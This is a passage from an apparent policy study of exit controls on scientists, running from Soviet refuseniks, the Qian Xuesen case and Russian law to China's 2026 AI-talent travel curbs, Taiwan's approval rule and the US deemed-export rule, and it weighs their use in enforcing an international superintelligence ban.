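People refused permission to emigrate became known as refuseniks. Officials often gave knowledge of state secrets as the reason, but no published law specified which jobs led to a travel bar or how long it lasted. The interior minister reportedly put the limit at five years. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe knew of dozens of longer cases, including that of Daniel Fradkin of Leningrad, who had done no classified work for more than twelve years. Officials also counted any military service as exposure to secrets. They refused Aron Buchman, who wanted to join his father in the United States, because he had been an army private in the 1960s.

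Senior scientists waited longest. Benjamin Levich, an electrochemist and corresponding member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had invitations from 15 American universities and spent most of the 1970s trying to leave. Aleksandr Lerner, a leading specialist in cybernetics, applied in 1971 and left in 1988. Viktor Brailovsky, a computer scientist, left in 1987 after a 15-year wait. Around the time Brailovsky left, the Jewish news agency JTA reported in *State secrecy grounds for denying emigration comes under scrutiny* that about 239 Jewish scientists had waited years for visas.

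Scientists who applied to leave could rarely work while they waited. Chemistry World's *Scientists who applied to emigrate from the Soviet Union* describes institutes that dismissed applicants on the day they applied, and refuseniks who lost access to laboratories, computers and specialist libraries. Yuri Magarshack, a theoretical physicist, lost his post as head of a Leningrad laboratory and spent eleven years as a refusenik, according to Spector's *Refuseniks Celebrate New Triumphs, Face New Hurdles*. The state could also prosecute people without jobs for "parasitism". In June 1977 a court sentenced Iosif Begun, who had lost his job after applying to leave, to two years of internal exile.

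Some refuseniks in Moscow started a physics seminar to keep their knowledge current. Its members should have received 90 issues of the journal *Physical Review Letters* between 1974 and 1976, but only 36 arrived. The Soviet state was wasting some of its best scientists, whereas a government enforcing a superintelligence ban might not mind if a former AI researcher's skills faded, since it would want nobody to use them. It would still have to find the researcher other work.

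### The education tax and the American response

In August 1972 the Soviet government also began requiring emigrants to repay what the state had spent on their higher education. For a scientist with an advanced degree, this could amount to many years' wages. The charge applied whether or not the person knew any secrets.

Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to American trade law. It denied normal tariffs and government credit to communist countries that refused their citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal sum to leave. The Soviet government stopped collecting the education tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still debating the amendment. When the amendment became law in January 1975, the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement that would have lowered tariffs.

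The emigration figures don't clearly show whether the Jackson-Vanik amendment helped. The number of Jews leaving the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to around 14,000 in 1976, which suggests that the law backfired. But it rose to about 51,000 in 1979 with the same law in force, then fell below 1,000 in 1984 as relations with the United States collapsed. The threat of trade penalties probably helped to end the tax, and after that emigration seems to have followed the general state of relations. A coalition of states that imposed exit controls could also face economic retaliation from outside.

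### Russia's law since 1996

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian Federation (1996) passed a law on leaving and entering the country. It begins by declaring everyone free to leave, but Article 15 makes an exception for people who have had access to information classified as top secret or "of special importance" and whose employment contract provides for a travel restriction. The state can bar them from leaving for up to five years after they last saw such information, and can extend the bar to ten. A government commission hears complaints. *Application of extrajudicial proceedings to dispute settlement* examines this procedure.

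This is a great improvement on the Soviet system, since the categories are public and the bar has an end date. Russia's Constitutional Court upheld the bar in 2012, although the European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against Russia over the same restriction. HSE's *Judgment of the Constitutional Court of 7 June 2012 № 14-П* summarises the 2012 case.

But the government has since extended travel bans to more and more people. Staff of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the KGB's main successor, have been unable to travel abroad since 2010, when a double agent exposed Russian spies in the United States and Britain. The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Fired FSB Agents From Traveling Abroad* (2019) reports on a law that bars dismissed staff from leaving the country for five years, whether or not they had access to secrets. Since December 2023, anyone under a travel ban has had to hand in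 their passport within five days of being notified, according to Asia-Plus' *Russians banned from travelling abroad have to hand over foreign passports* (2023). Amendments that took effect in February 2024 allowed travel bans on defence lawyers who read top-secret files. The New Times' *Lawyers working on cases involving state secrets have been restricted* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Justice summons these lawyers to ask for their passports and may annul the passports if they refuse.

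Other restrictions have no legal basis. According to an investigation described by The Moscow Times (2023), Kremlin employees could no longer leave Russia, although the president's spokesman denied that officials faced any ban. A year later, sources inside the state told Reuters that the rules for officials were "chaotic" and covered even friendly countries. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that the government feared foreign states would entrap officials or extradite them to the West. Article 15's limits on time and access have therefore done little for people whose employers forbid them to leave.

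### The United States and the Chinese scientists

The American restrictions were much narrower. Foreigners could leave the United States without permission, so the government had to issue an individual order against each person it wanted to stop, as Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson explained to his Chinese counterpart in 1955 (Johnson, *Despatch 2 from Geneva*, 1955). The orders began after China entered the Korean War, although Qian's case started a few months earlier. *Chinese Students in the United States, 1948-55* (Committee on Educational Interchange Policy, 1956) reports that the Immigration Service issued about 150, all against people whose skills might have helped China's government. The Wilson Center puts the number at roughly 175. While the orders were in force, 314 Chinese without highly technical skills left freely.

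Qian was the most important of those the government held. He came from China in 1935 to study aeronautics, became an expert on rockets at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), worked on classified projects and gained permanent residence in 1947. On 6 June 1950 he lost his security clearance because the FBI believed he had joined the Communist Party in 1938, according to the online essay *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*. That summer he prepared to return to China.

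The most detailed official account of what followed comes from Wang Bingnan, China's negotiator in Geneva, who described the case to Johnson in August 1955. Johnson reported it to Washington (Johnson (1955), in *Telegram 354 from Geneva*). According to Wang, American agents seized Qian's baggage in August 1950, alleging that it contained classified material, and on 23 August the government ordered him not to leave. The Immigration Service arrested him on 7 September and released him on $15,000 bail about two weeks later. A Caltech dean said the baggage held only Qian's own research and published books. Johnson did not dispute the dates, but said it was a question of fact whether Qian had tried to take secrets.

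Immigration officials then wanted to deport Qian as a Communist, while defence officials wanted to keep him because of what he knew. By 1953 he was under one order to leave the country and another forbidding him to. For five years he could not travel beyond Los Angeles County. The FBI tapped his telephone, opened his mail and followed his family.

In June 1954 the Defense Department informally reviewed the Chinese it was still holding and found only one, Qian, who could not be allowed to go, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Delegation* (1954). The telegram adds that he "no longer wishes to leave". A year later Qian wrote to a senior Chinese leader asking for help to return. He may have changed his mind, or he may have told American officials what they wanted to hear.

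By then the United States wanted to get its own citizens out of Chinese prisons, and the detentions were making that harder. A month before the Defense Department's review, Drumright had warned his State Department superiors in *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States* that holding the Chinese made China's complaints look justified. He thought very few, if any, of the 120 still under orders were important enough to endanger American security. The Justice and Defense departments would review the cases only if diplomats promised to trade the Chinese for American prisoners. Drumright thought this "dubious morally and legally", and pointed out that it had nothing to do with the original reason for holding them.

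The government revoked the order against Qian on 3 August 1955. Hoover (1955) reported in *Telegram 678 to Geneva* that Qian planned to sail on 17 September. China put him in charge of its new missile research academy the following year and tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

### Why holding Qian failed

The usual lesson is that the United States drove a loyal scientist to its enemy. According to *The American Promise*, a Macmillan history textbook, former secretary of the navy Dan Kimball called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did" and said "we forced him to go".

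The order of events partly supports him. Qian had lived in the United States for fifteen years and prepared to leave within months of losing his clearance, so suspicion is the most likely cause of his first attempt to go. There may have been other causes, since about 1,000 Chinese students returned home in 1949 and 1950, when China's new government was recruiting educated people. The detention came too late to have caused his decision to leave, but five years of surveillance gave him little reason to reconsider.

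China would not have got Qian if the detention had continued. But to prolong it, the US government would have had to confine a man whom no court had convicted of spying, while China continued to hold Americans. A democracy that detains a foreign scientist should expect his country to put pressure on it to release him, so a plan that works only if the detention never ends is a poor one.

The detention was also meant to let Qian's knowledge go out of date. President Eisenhower reportedly approved his release because any secrets he had known in 1950 were "by now outdated", according to Feedbagel's *America's Strategic Blunder*, a second-hand summary of the online essay. This may well have been true of particular secrets. A 1998 American intelligence briefing alleged that Qian took Titan missile technology to China, but Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret*, showed that this was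 impossible because the first Titan development contract dates from October 1955, after he had left.

China gained a scientist who could choose designs, train engineers and run a large programme. Qian kept those abilities during his detention, as he continued to teach at Caltech and published a textbook on control systems in 1954. The five years of detention may also have delayed China's progress by less than five years. China was fighting in Korea until 1953, and its missile engineers later relied heavily on rockets and advisers that the Soviet Union began to send in 1957.

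Waiting for researchers' knowledge to become outdated would work even less well under a superintelligence ban. Qian's secrets became outdated because American engineers kept building better rockets. If participant states stopped frontier AI research, their former researchers would still know some of the best methods anyone had, unless states outside the ban developed better ones. A five-year travel bar would then work mainly by letting the researchers' practical skills fade from disuse.

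The other Chinese scientists' cases were different. In June 1954, 57 of the 124 on the government's list apparently wanted to return to China. Orders were still in force against 129 people on 24 March 1955, and only 36 of them had left by September (Dulles, *Telegram 752 to Geneva*, 1955). The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy counted 39 departures by the end of the year, about a quarter of everyone the government had barred from leaving. It argued that many had never objected to the orders, and that some had applied to leave only to appease the Chinese authorities, knowing that they would have to stay. The committee belonged to an institute that had helped to run the American aid programme for Chinese students, so it had some reason to present the policy favourably.

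An alternative explanation is that people had found jobs and settled down after four years. If so, a temporary bar can stop some departures permanently. But the bar was a hardship for anyone with family elsewhere. Wei-Yuan Huang, a chemist at Harvard, wanted to rejoin his family in Hong Kong. He and 25 others petitioned Eisenhower, writing that they had never seen classified information and were losing "the best years of our lives". The Harvard Crimson's *The Paper Curtain* (1954) reported that they had received no answer.

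The government's own review suggests that it held more than a hundred people for the sake of one. A rule based on AI researchers' job titles would probably be just as wasteful.

### Secrets and dissent

Soviet exit control mostly stopped people from leaving, and it probably also slowed the spread of ideas. Ganguli found that American scientists cited Soviet papers more often after the papers' authors had moved to the United States, which suggests that the closed border had limited the spread of even published work.

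Achieving this took a great deal of coercion. The state had to guard its borders, read international mail and rely on employers and the KGB to report people who wanted to leave. The system also involved families. Among the emigrants in the American survey, 73% had needed written approval from their parents, who risked harassment if they gave it. OVIR refused to let Lerner's grown son leave because his leaving would divide the family, but it also refused to let Lerner leave. After the dancer Rudolf Nureyev defected in 1961, the authorities would not let his mother visit him, a warning to anyone else who might leave without permission.

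These refusals may have done little to protect secrets. Officials let Leonid Pisman emigrate but held his colleague Levich, whose seniority might explain the difference. In Kiev, however, they released Ilya Goldenfeld but held Valery Kislik, who had worked under him. If both men knew the same secrets, holding Kislik protected very little. Officials may have known of differences that outsiders did not, but that would not explain why they drafted some applicants into the army, which then exposed them to "state secrets". The number of exit visas also changed faster than the number of people with dangerous knowledge could have.

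Secrecy also gave officials a convenient way to punish dissent. In 1978 an OVIR colonel told Viktor Nekipelov, a poet and human rights activist, that he could not leave "on security grounds". Nekipelov replied that he had never had access to state secrets and was really being refused for his dissenting views, according to *Right to Leave, September 1977-November 1978* (2021), from the English edition of the underground Soviet bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events. Andrei Sakharov's case is less clear. He had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and undoubtedly knew secrets, but he had lost his access to classified work in 1968, and by 1975 he was the country's best-known dissident. When officials cited secrecy to stop him from collecting the Nobel Peace Prize that year, nobody outside the government could tell whether his knowledge or his dissent had mattered more.

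The same ambiguity would arise if a government enforcing a superintelligence ban refused to let a potential whistleblower leave. Because a closed border does not stop people from working remotely or sending files, the government would also have to monitor private communications.

In 1987, seventy scientists from twelve countries proposed a much milder rule to the Soviet government. According to JTA, they wanted a law that defined national security, a travel bar of no more than one year after a scientist's last access to secrets, and a requirement to tell scientists about the restriction before they started the work. Most people now at AI companies took their jobs without such a warning. Under that standard, a government could restrict future recruits to sensitive work from leaving, but not the researchers it would most fear losing when a ban began.

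## Requiring permission to leave: China and Taiwan today

China's restrictions on travel by AI specialists, in place since 2025, are the closest existing precedent for an exit control on AI researchers. In 2026 the government published two sets of rules that can affect these specialists, but almost everything known about who needs permission to travel comes from journalists' unnamed sources. Taiwan, a democracy, has a published statute that also requires some technologists to get permission, but only for trips to mainland China.

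### From advice to approval

For years, Chinese authorities have held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Nuclear scientists also face travel limits, which sometimes extend to their families, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. These limits did not cover most of China's leading AI researchers, who work for private companies.

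China's government began with advice rather than a formal ban. In early 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal China's progress, or that the United States would detain them and use them as leverage in negotiations.

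Around the same time, DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The article dates this to 2026 but also says it came shortly after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which was in January 2025, so 2025 is almost certainly right. The stated reason was that employees might have access to state or commercial secrets. The demand was sometimes presented as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, which would make it hard for an employee to know whom to challenge.

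In March 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly stopped two founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving the country. Manus had closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore after an American firm led a $75 million investment in May 2025, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. China's economic planning agency summoned the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules. They then learned that they could not leave. This account comes from three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

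In April the planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Manus's earlier shareholders bought the company back, and Xiao and Ji have been running it independently again since 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). It is unclear whether they can now travel. Keeping them in China probably gave the government more leverage over Meta, so it may have barred them from leaving more because of the sale than because of what they knew.

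By May 2026 the restrictions covered a wider group. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun to require approval for overseas travel by people in advanced AI work if the agencies considered them strategically important. The article named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the affected employers and again relied on anonymous sources. The restrictions applied to founders, researchers and executives, but Nusca notes that nobody outside the system knew whether seniority or role determined who was included. The Next Web adds that staff at other private firms had to give up their passports, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the approval requirement.

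On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary of the report, says this was not a blanket ban on travel and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. Another summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), says officials planned to add more people over time and had already told several specialists that their relatives must ask permission.

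A government that restricts travel by a researcher's relatives can let the researcher go abroad with less risk of them not returning. An engineer whose family is still in China has a strong reason to come back from a foreign conference. Soviet exit control used family ties in much the same way. These restrictions also take some freedom from people who know nothing about AI because of a relative's job.

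### What the 2026 exit rules allow

The Chinese government has published a regulation on exit and entry, State Council Decree No. 841, but not the approval system that Bloomberg describes. Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation on 22 July 2026 and it was published on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focuses on safety warnings for travellers and does not mention technology.

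Article 4 of China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* lists three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving. Sinocism (2026) gives them in Chinese and English.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
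| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | None stated |

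The ground most relevant to AI researchers is therefore the only one without a time limit. Russia's law caps a secrecy bar at ten years. Article 4 also leaves the decision to a government department and does not require a prior conviction.

Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how broadly the technology ground applies. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that it applies only to someone who has broken a rule, and that a person's occupation or employer is not enough. The Japanese trade-control body CISTEC says in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) that the article gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there is a risk to national security, even without a breach of export-control law. The wording favours Song and Guan, because the article mentions a violation as well as a danger.

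That requirement may not protect researchers much. Song and Guan warn companies that cloud storage, remote access, a conversation or a portable device could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They advise firms to review core technical staff before foreign trips and to look closely at anyone planning to join an overseas competitor. A cautious employer that followed this advice might discourage many people who had broken no rule from travelling.

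Article 3 also requires travellers to give a truthful reason for their journey. Officials can check the reason by questioning travellers and demanding documents or electronic data, and may refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement. An engineer who claimed to be going on holiday but had arranged a job interview would run a serious risk of being refused exit.

Article 6 entitles a person barred from leaving to written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to seek redress. This would have been an improvement on the Soviet system, in which officials usually refused people orally, but the authorities need not notify someone if doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation. They could easily apply this exception to AI researchers, since the bar would itself rest on security. A researcher might then learn of the bar only at the airport, without the information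 needed to challenge it. Article 6 also does not name a court or other body to hear complaints.

None of this explains the reported approval system. Song and Guan say the regulation creates no new general duty to get permission before leaving, and Article 4 does not cover a spouse who has done nothing wrong. 吳 nevertheless presents the regulation as the legal basis for the later restrictions. A better candidate for that basis is Article 12 of China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, which lets State Council departments bar citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests. The government has not said which law it relies on.

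Employers can also stop people from leaving without using either law. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's approval rules and custody of passports from a formal exit ban, which an authorised government body imposes and border officers enforce. They are writing about public officials, but the distinction applies equally to a private-sector engineer, who may be legally free to leave but cannot travel without a passport.

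The Cyberspace Administration of China said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). This fits the text of Article 4, but the state may not regard a senior AI researcher as an ordinary traveller. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the authorities could define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily. He added that outsiders would learn how China used the power only once there were cases.

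### Rules for companies that send staff abroad

A separate regulation on outbound investment, State Council Order No. 837, took effect on 1 July 2026. It limits what companies and investors may do with technology whose export China prohibits. As quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, the restricted activities include sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad.

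*《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读*, by three other lawyers at Han Kun (兰, 王 and 解, 2026), describes the order as the State Council's first administrative regulation on outbound investment. The order ranks above the ministry rules that previously governed the field, and it covers individual residents as well as companies. A founder who wanted to move a start-up overseas, as Manus's founders did, would now have to consider it.

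The order could be more useful to a superintelligence ban than a bar on leaving. It covers cross-border technical guidance, so it can apply to an engineer who advises a foreign team by video call without leaving the country. It also doesn't restrict travel that involves no prohibited technology. However, its restriction on sending staff covers an AI method only if that method is on the list of prohibited exports.

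### Little evidence of effects

No public figures exist on how many Chinese AI specialists have asked for permission to travel, been refused, or stayed abroad to avoid the controls. Without those figures, nobody can show that the controls have kept knowledge in China. The approval system might be stopping important moves or mostly delaying holiday travel.

Migration figures would not be enough to show whether the new restrictions keep researchers from leaving. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, so most of the fall probably happened before the restrictions. China also changed other policies at the same time. In April 2026 it told leading AI companies to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, and some start-ups with foreign parent companies were considering moving their legal home back to China. If fewer researchers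 leave in the next few years, these changes may be part of the reason.

According to 黃, Bloomberg suggested in September that ambitious engineers might have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work in China and a life abroad. This prediction is reasonable but unproven. Early departures could be a large loss for China, because someone who leaves at 25 may spend a whole career working for a foreign company. They would matter less under a superintelligence ban, because a junior engineer knows fewer frontier methods and those methods would no longer be improving at home.

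Manus is the best-known case of founders who moved early, though they do not seem to have left to escape exit controls. China Money Network says moving its legal home to Singapore let the company get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms. The move did not protect Xiao and Ji when they went to Beijing. Other founders abroad may decide to stay out of China.

A government that makes it difficult to leave also makes returning less attractive. This would hurt China, since some of DeepSeek's researchers had come back from American institutions. The same problem would arise under a ban, because participant states would want their scientists in non-participant states to come home.

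DeepSeek also publishes technical papers and lets anyone download its models, so travel restrictions on its staff can protect only what the company doesn't publish. The restrictions may be more valuable to China for keeping skilled people working at Chinese companies. If so, better pay and more computing power might work just as well. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, said "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

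### Taiwan's narrower rule

Alexander Yen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article that it would be unthinkable for Western governments to restrict AI researchers as China has. Where the public has paid to train or support strategic talent, he would still allow cooling-off periods, repayment clauses or reporting after a job ends. In Taiwan, whether someone needs permission to travel already depends on public funding.

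Taiwan's Act Governing Relations between the People of the Taiwan Area and the Mainland Area requires certain officials and people with access to secrets to get approval to visit mainland China. In May 2022, the legislature extended the requirement to people who work on "national core key technologies" with government commissions, subsidies or investment above a set level. The requirement continues for three years after the funding ends or the person leaves the job.

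The interior ministry convenes a committee to review each application, and the National Security Bureau, the justice ministry and the Mainland Affairs Council take part. Anyone who travels without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, very roughly $65,000 to $325,000.

Taiwan's government published its first list of core technologies in December 2023. Its 22 entries covered defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security, including the manufacture of chips at 14 nanometres and below. The list did not include AI as a separate field, so the rule did not cover people merely because they developed language models.

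Taiwan's rule restricts people much less than China's reported system does. It covers only one destination, so a researcher is still free to go to Tokyo or California. The list of covered technologies is public, so anyone who takes government money for such work can find out about the condition beforehand. The scientists who petitioned the Soviet government in 1987 wanted the same advance notice, though they proposed a period of one year and Taiwan's is three.

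The rule's effect is much harder to judge, because its published terms do not show how many people the committee has turned down or how many would otherwise have taken their skills to China. A fine may do little to deter someone who plans to move permanently and has a well-paid job waiting.

The rule also cannot stop leaks that don't require a visit to mainland China. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three current or former engineers of the chipmaker TSMC with obtaining secrets about its most advanced process, allegedly to the benefit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier. The prosecutors relied on Taiwan's national security and trade secrets laws, which punish taking information no matter where it goes.

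The link to public money is the feature of Taiwan's rule that a superintelligence ban would find hardest to copy. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so a similar rule would miss most of the people a coalition would worry about. A participant state could attach the permission requirement to something else, such as a licence to do what the MIRI draft calls "Controlled" research, but this would still miss people who had left frontier AI before the ban began.

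A coalition would also have to keep a list of destinations. Taiwan's task is fairly simple because it is mainly worried about one government. A researcher could avoid a coalition's rule by flying to another participant state and travelling on from there, unless all the participants shared information about restricted people. Taiwan's law has the same weakness, since a traveller can reach Shanghai through Tokyo, but people who plan to return have a reason to obey because they could be fined when they do.

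### Turning China's controls to a shared ban

China built its restrictions to win a technological race. In that race, it has the most reason to keep the people who can do the most for Chinese companies, and it worries most about them leaving for the United States. If China joined a prohibition, it would need to change whom the restrictions covered and which journeys they stopped. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China would lead the same coalition, so a Chinese researcher who moved to California to work on AI safety or medical diagnosis would pose little danger to the ban. China might still want to keep that researcher for commercial reasons.

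The Chinese government could probably adapt these laws quickly. It already lists technologies that companies may not export. If it added banned training methods to those lists, sharing the methods abroad would break export rules and could trigger the technology ground in Article 4. Order No. 837 would restrict companies from sending staff to teach them. If China also outlawed restricted research by its citizens overseas, it could use the second ground to keep people in the country for up to three years after they came home.

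Article 4's wording would need to change because it refers to China's own industrial and technological security, whereas a prohibition would protect every country. Chinese officials could argue that any move towards superintelligence threatens China too, but mentioning the treaty explicitly would give researchers clearer warning. The text should also set a maximum length for the bar, which the technology ground lacks.

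Other participants might have good reason to distrust exit controls, which stop knowledge from spreading but also keep a skilled team inside one country. If China prevented its best AI engineers from leaving, American officials could not easily tell whether it was containing dangerous knowledge or preserving the ability to restart a programme quickly. The employment monitoring in the MIRI draft might help, because inspectors could check that the engineers had moved to permitted work. Inspectors would still need to check chips and facilities, since employment records can be false.

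Under the MIRI draft, China would not have to choose between the two purposes, because each state would decide how to prevent banned research. China could therefore keep its present controls and describe them as compliance, while the United States let its researchers travel freely. To prevent this, the treaty would need to include a rule that participation does not justify refusing researchers permission to travel to another participant state for permitted work.

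Any exemption for whistleblowers would also have to cover their relatives. If a Chinese researcher went abroad on an approved trip and told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre, a spouse and children in China might be unable to follow. The draft's promises of asylum and safe-conduct documents would do little to help that family unless China also agreed to let them leave.

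## Licensing access to knowledge: the deemed-export rule

A government can let scientists leave but limit what they learn before they go. The Netherlands, for example, could have restricted which centrifuge documents Abdul Qadeer Khan saw.

The United States' deemed-export rule requires a licence to share controlled technical information with many of the foreigners who work or study there, because they could easily take the information home. According to the Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), the United States was then the only member of the international export-control groups with such a rule. The others relied largely on visa checks, intelligence and intellectual property law.

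### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines a deemed export as the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use such an item. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, so a foreign employee may run a controlled program without a licence but needs one to read its source code.

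Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), controlled information is released when a foreign person learns it by inspecting an item, or when someone shares it with them in speech or writing. A conversation at a whiteboard can count as a release. According to the bureau's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), glancing at a machine usually doesn't, and neither does having a password to a controlled database without using it.

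The statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident ("green card" holder) or a protected individual, such as a refugee. Information shared with a foreign person counts as going to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

| Person working in the United States | How the rule treats a release |
|---|---|
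| US citizen, by birth or naturalisation | Not a deemed export |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Not a deemed export |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Export to China |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada, on a US work visa | Export to Canada |
| British citizen born in Iran, on a work visa | Export to Britain |

Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that American rules on weapons exports are stricter and count every citizenship a person has held. The Commerce Department's inspector general wanted the dual-use rule to count country of birth as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided against this in 2006, reasoning that the country people choose to belong to matters more than where they were born. If somebody's status is unclear, officials look at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports*.

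Research meant for publication is exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may still check a paper for patent problems or its own confidential data. The exemption ends if the researchers or their employer decide to keep the results secret, and it never covers controlled information that others give the researchers for the work. Most university research on AI is therefore exempt, but the unpublished methods of commercial laboratories can fall under the rule.

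### An engineer at an AI company

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco wants to hire an engineer who is a Chinese citizen and needs an H-1B work visa. On the visa petition, the company must certify either that it needs no export licence for what the engineer will see, or that it will get one before giving access (Upadhyay, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, 2026).

The company first has to classify its technology. It can ignore its published papers and models that anyone can download. Its secret training code is subject to the regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* explains that a company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to the employee's home country. The control list has traditionally had no general entry for methods of training language models, so the engineer could probably see the company's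 most valuable AI research without a licence, although Upadhyay warns that some training parameters may require one.

If the job does involve listed technology, the company applies to the bureau, which judges the request as it would an export to China and may consult the departments of Defense, Energy and State. While the request is pending, the company has to keep the engineer away from the controlled files. Licences usually come with conditions, such as a limit on the technical level of what the engineer may see. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee pointed out that these conditions can make the best-qualified candidate a poor choice for the job. A company that shares the technology without a licence risks a civil fine of about $374,000 or more for each violation, and a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison.

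If the engineer gets a green card, the company no longer needs a licence to share anything with them. If the engineer resigns and buys a ticket to Beijing, the rule gives nobody the power to stop the trip. Without a licence, taking controlled files along or explaining their contents to colleagues there would still be illegal.

### Few refusals, and a proposal to start again

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee published the best available figures on licences, which are now almost twenty years old.

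| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Returned without a decision | Average days to process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 16% | 87 |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 7% | 62 |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 13% | 42 |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 10% | 40 |
| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 13% | 40 |
| 2007 | 1,056 | 85% | 14% | 40 |

Officials returned applications that were incomplete or unnecessary. Over five years they rejected only 24, between one and nine a year, or a little over half of one per cent. Many of the successful applications were for Chinese citizens. In 2002, 40% of the 777 licences that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved for China were for deemed exports, which would be about half of all the deemed-export licences it approved that year.

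Even with a low refusal rate, the rule may have deterred companies from applying when they expected a refusal, and the conditions on approved licences may have protected the most sensitive information. But three companies accounted for 54% of recent applications, which is hard to explain if every firm that employed foreign engineers was following the rule. The committee thought that many organisations either did not know about the rule or had arranged their work so that it did not apply. By 2006 the government had brought only one deemed-export violation to trial, partly because such cases are difficult to prove.

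The committee, whose chairman was Norman Augustine, a former head of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, concluded that the system "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose". It had several reasons:

- Foreigners could get most of the controlled knowledge from other countries.
- The control list was so long that it included police handcuffs and mass-market computers.
- Most export violations the committee knew of, of all kinds, involved US citizens, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover.
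- Information about using a piece of equipment counted only if it covered all of six functions, from installation to refurbishing. Two people could learn three each and pool what they knew.

The committee wanted "high walls" around "small fields", meaning strict control of a few technologies with serious military uses and little control of the rest. Officials would assess a foreigner's probable loyalty from their birthplace, past homes and activities as well as their most recent citizenship. They would then ask whether the information was classified, whether its military use was significant, and whether it was easily available outside the United States. Companies and universities with good records could become "Trusted Entities" and share unclassified information internally without separate licences.

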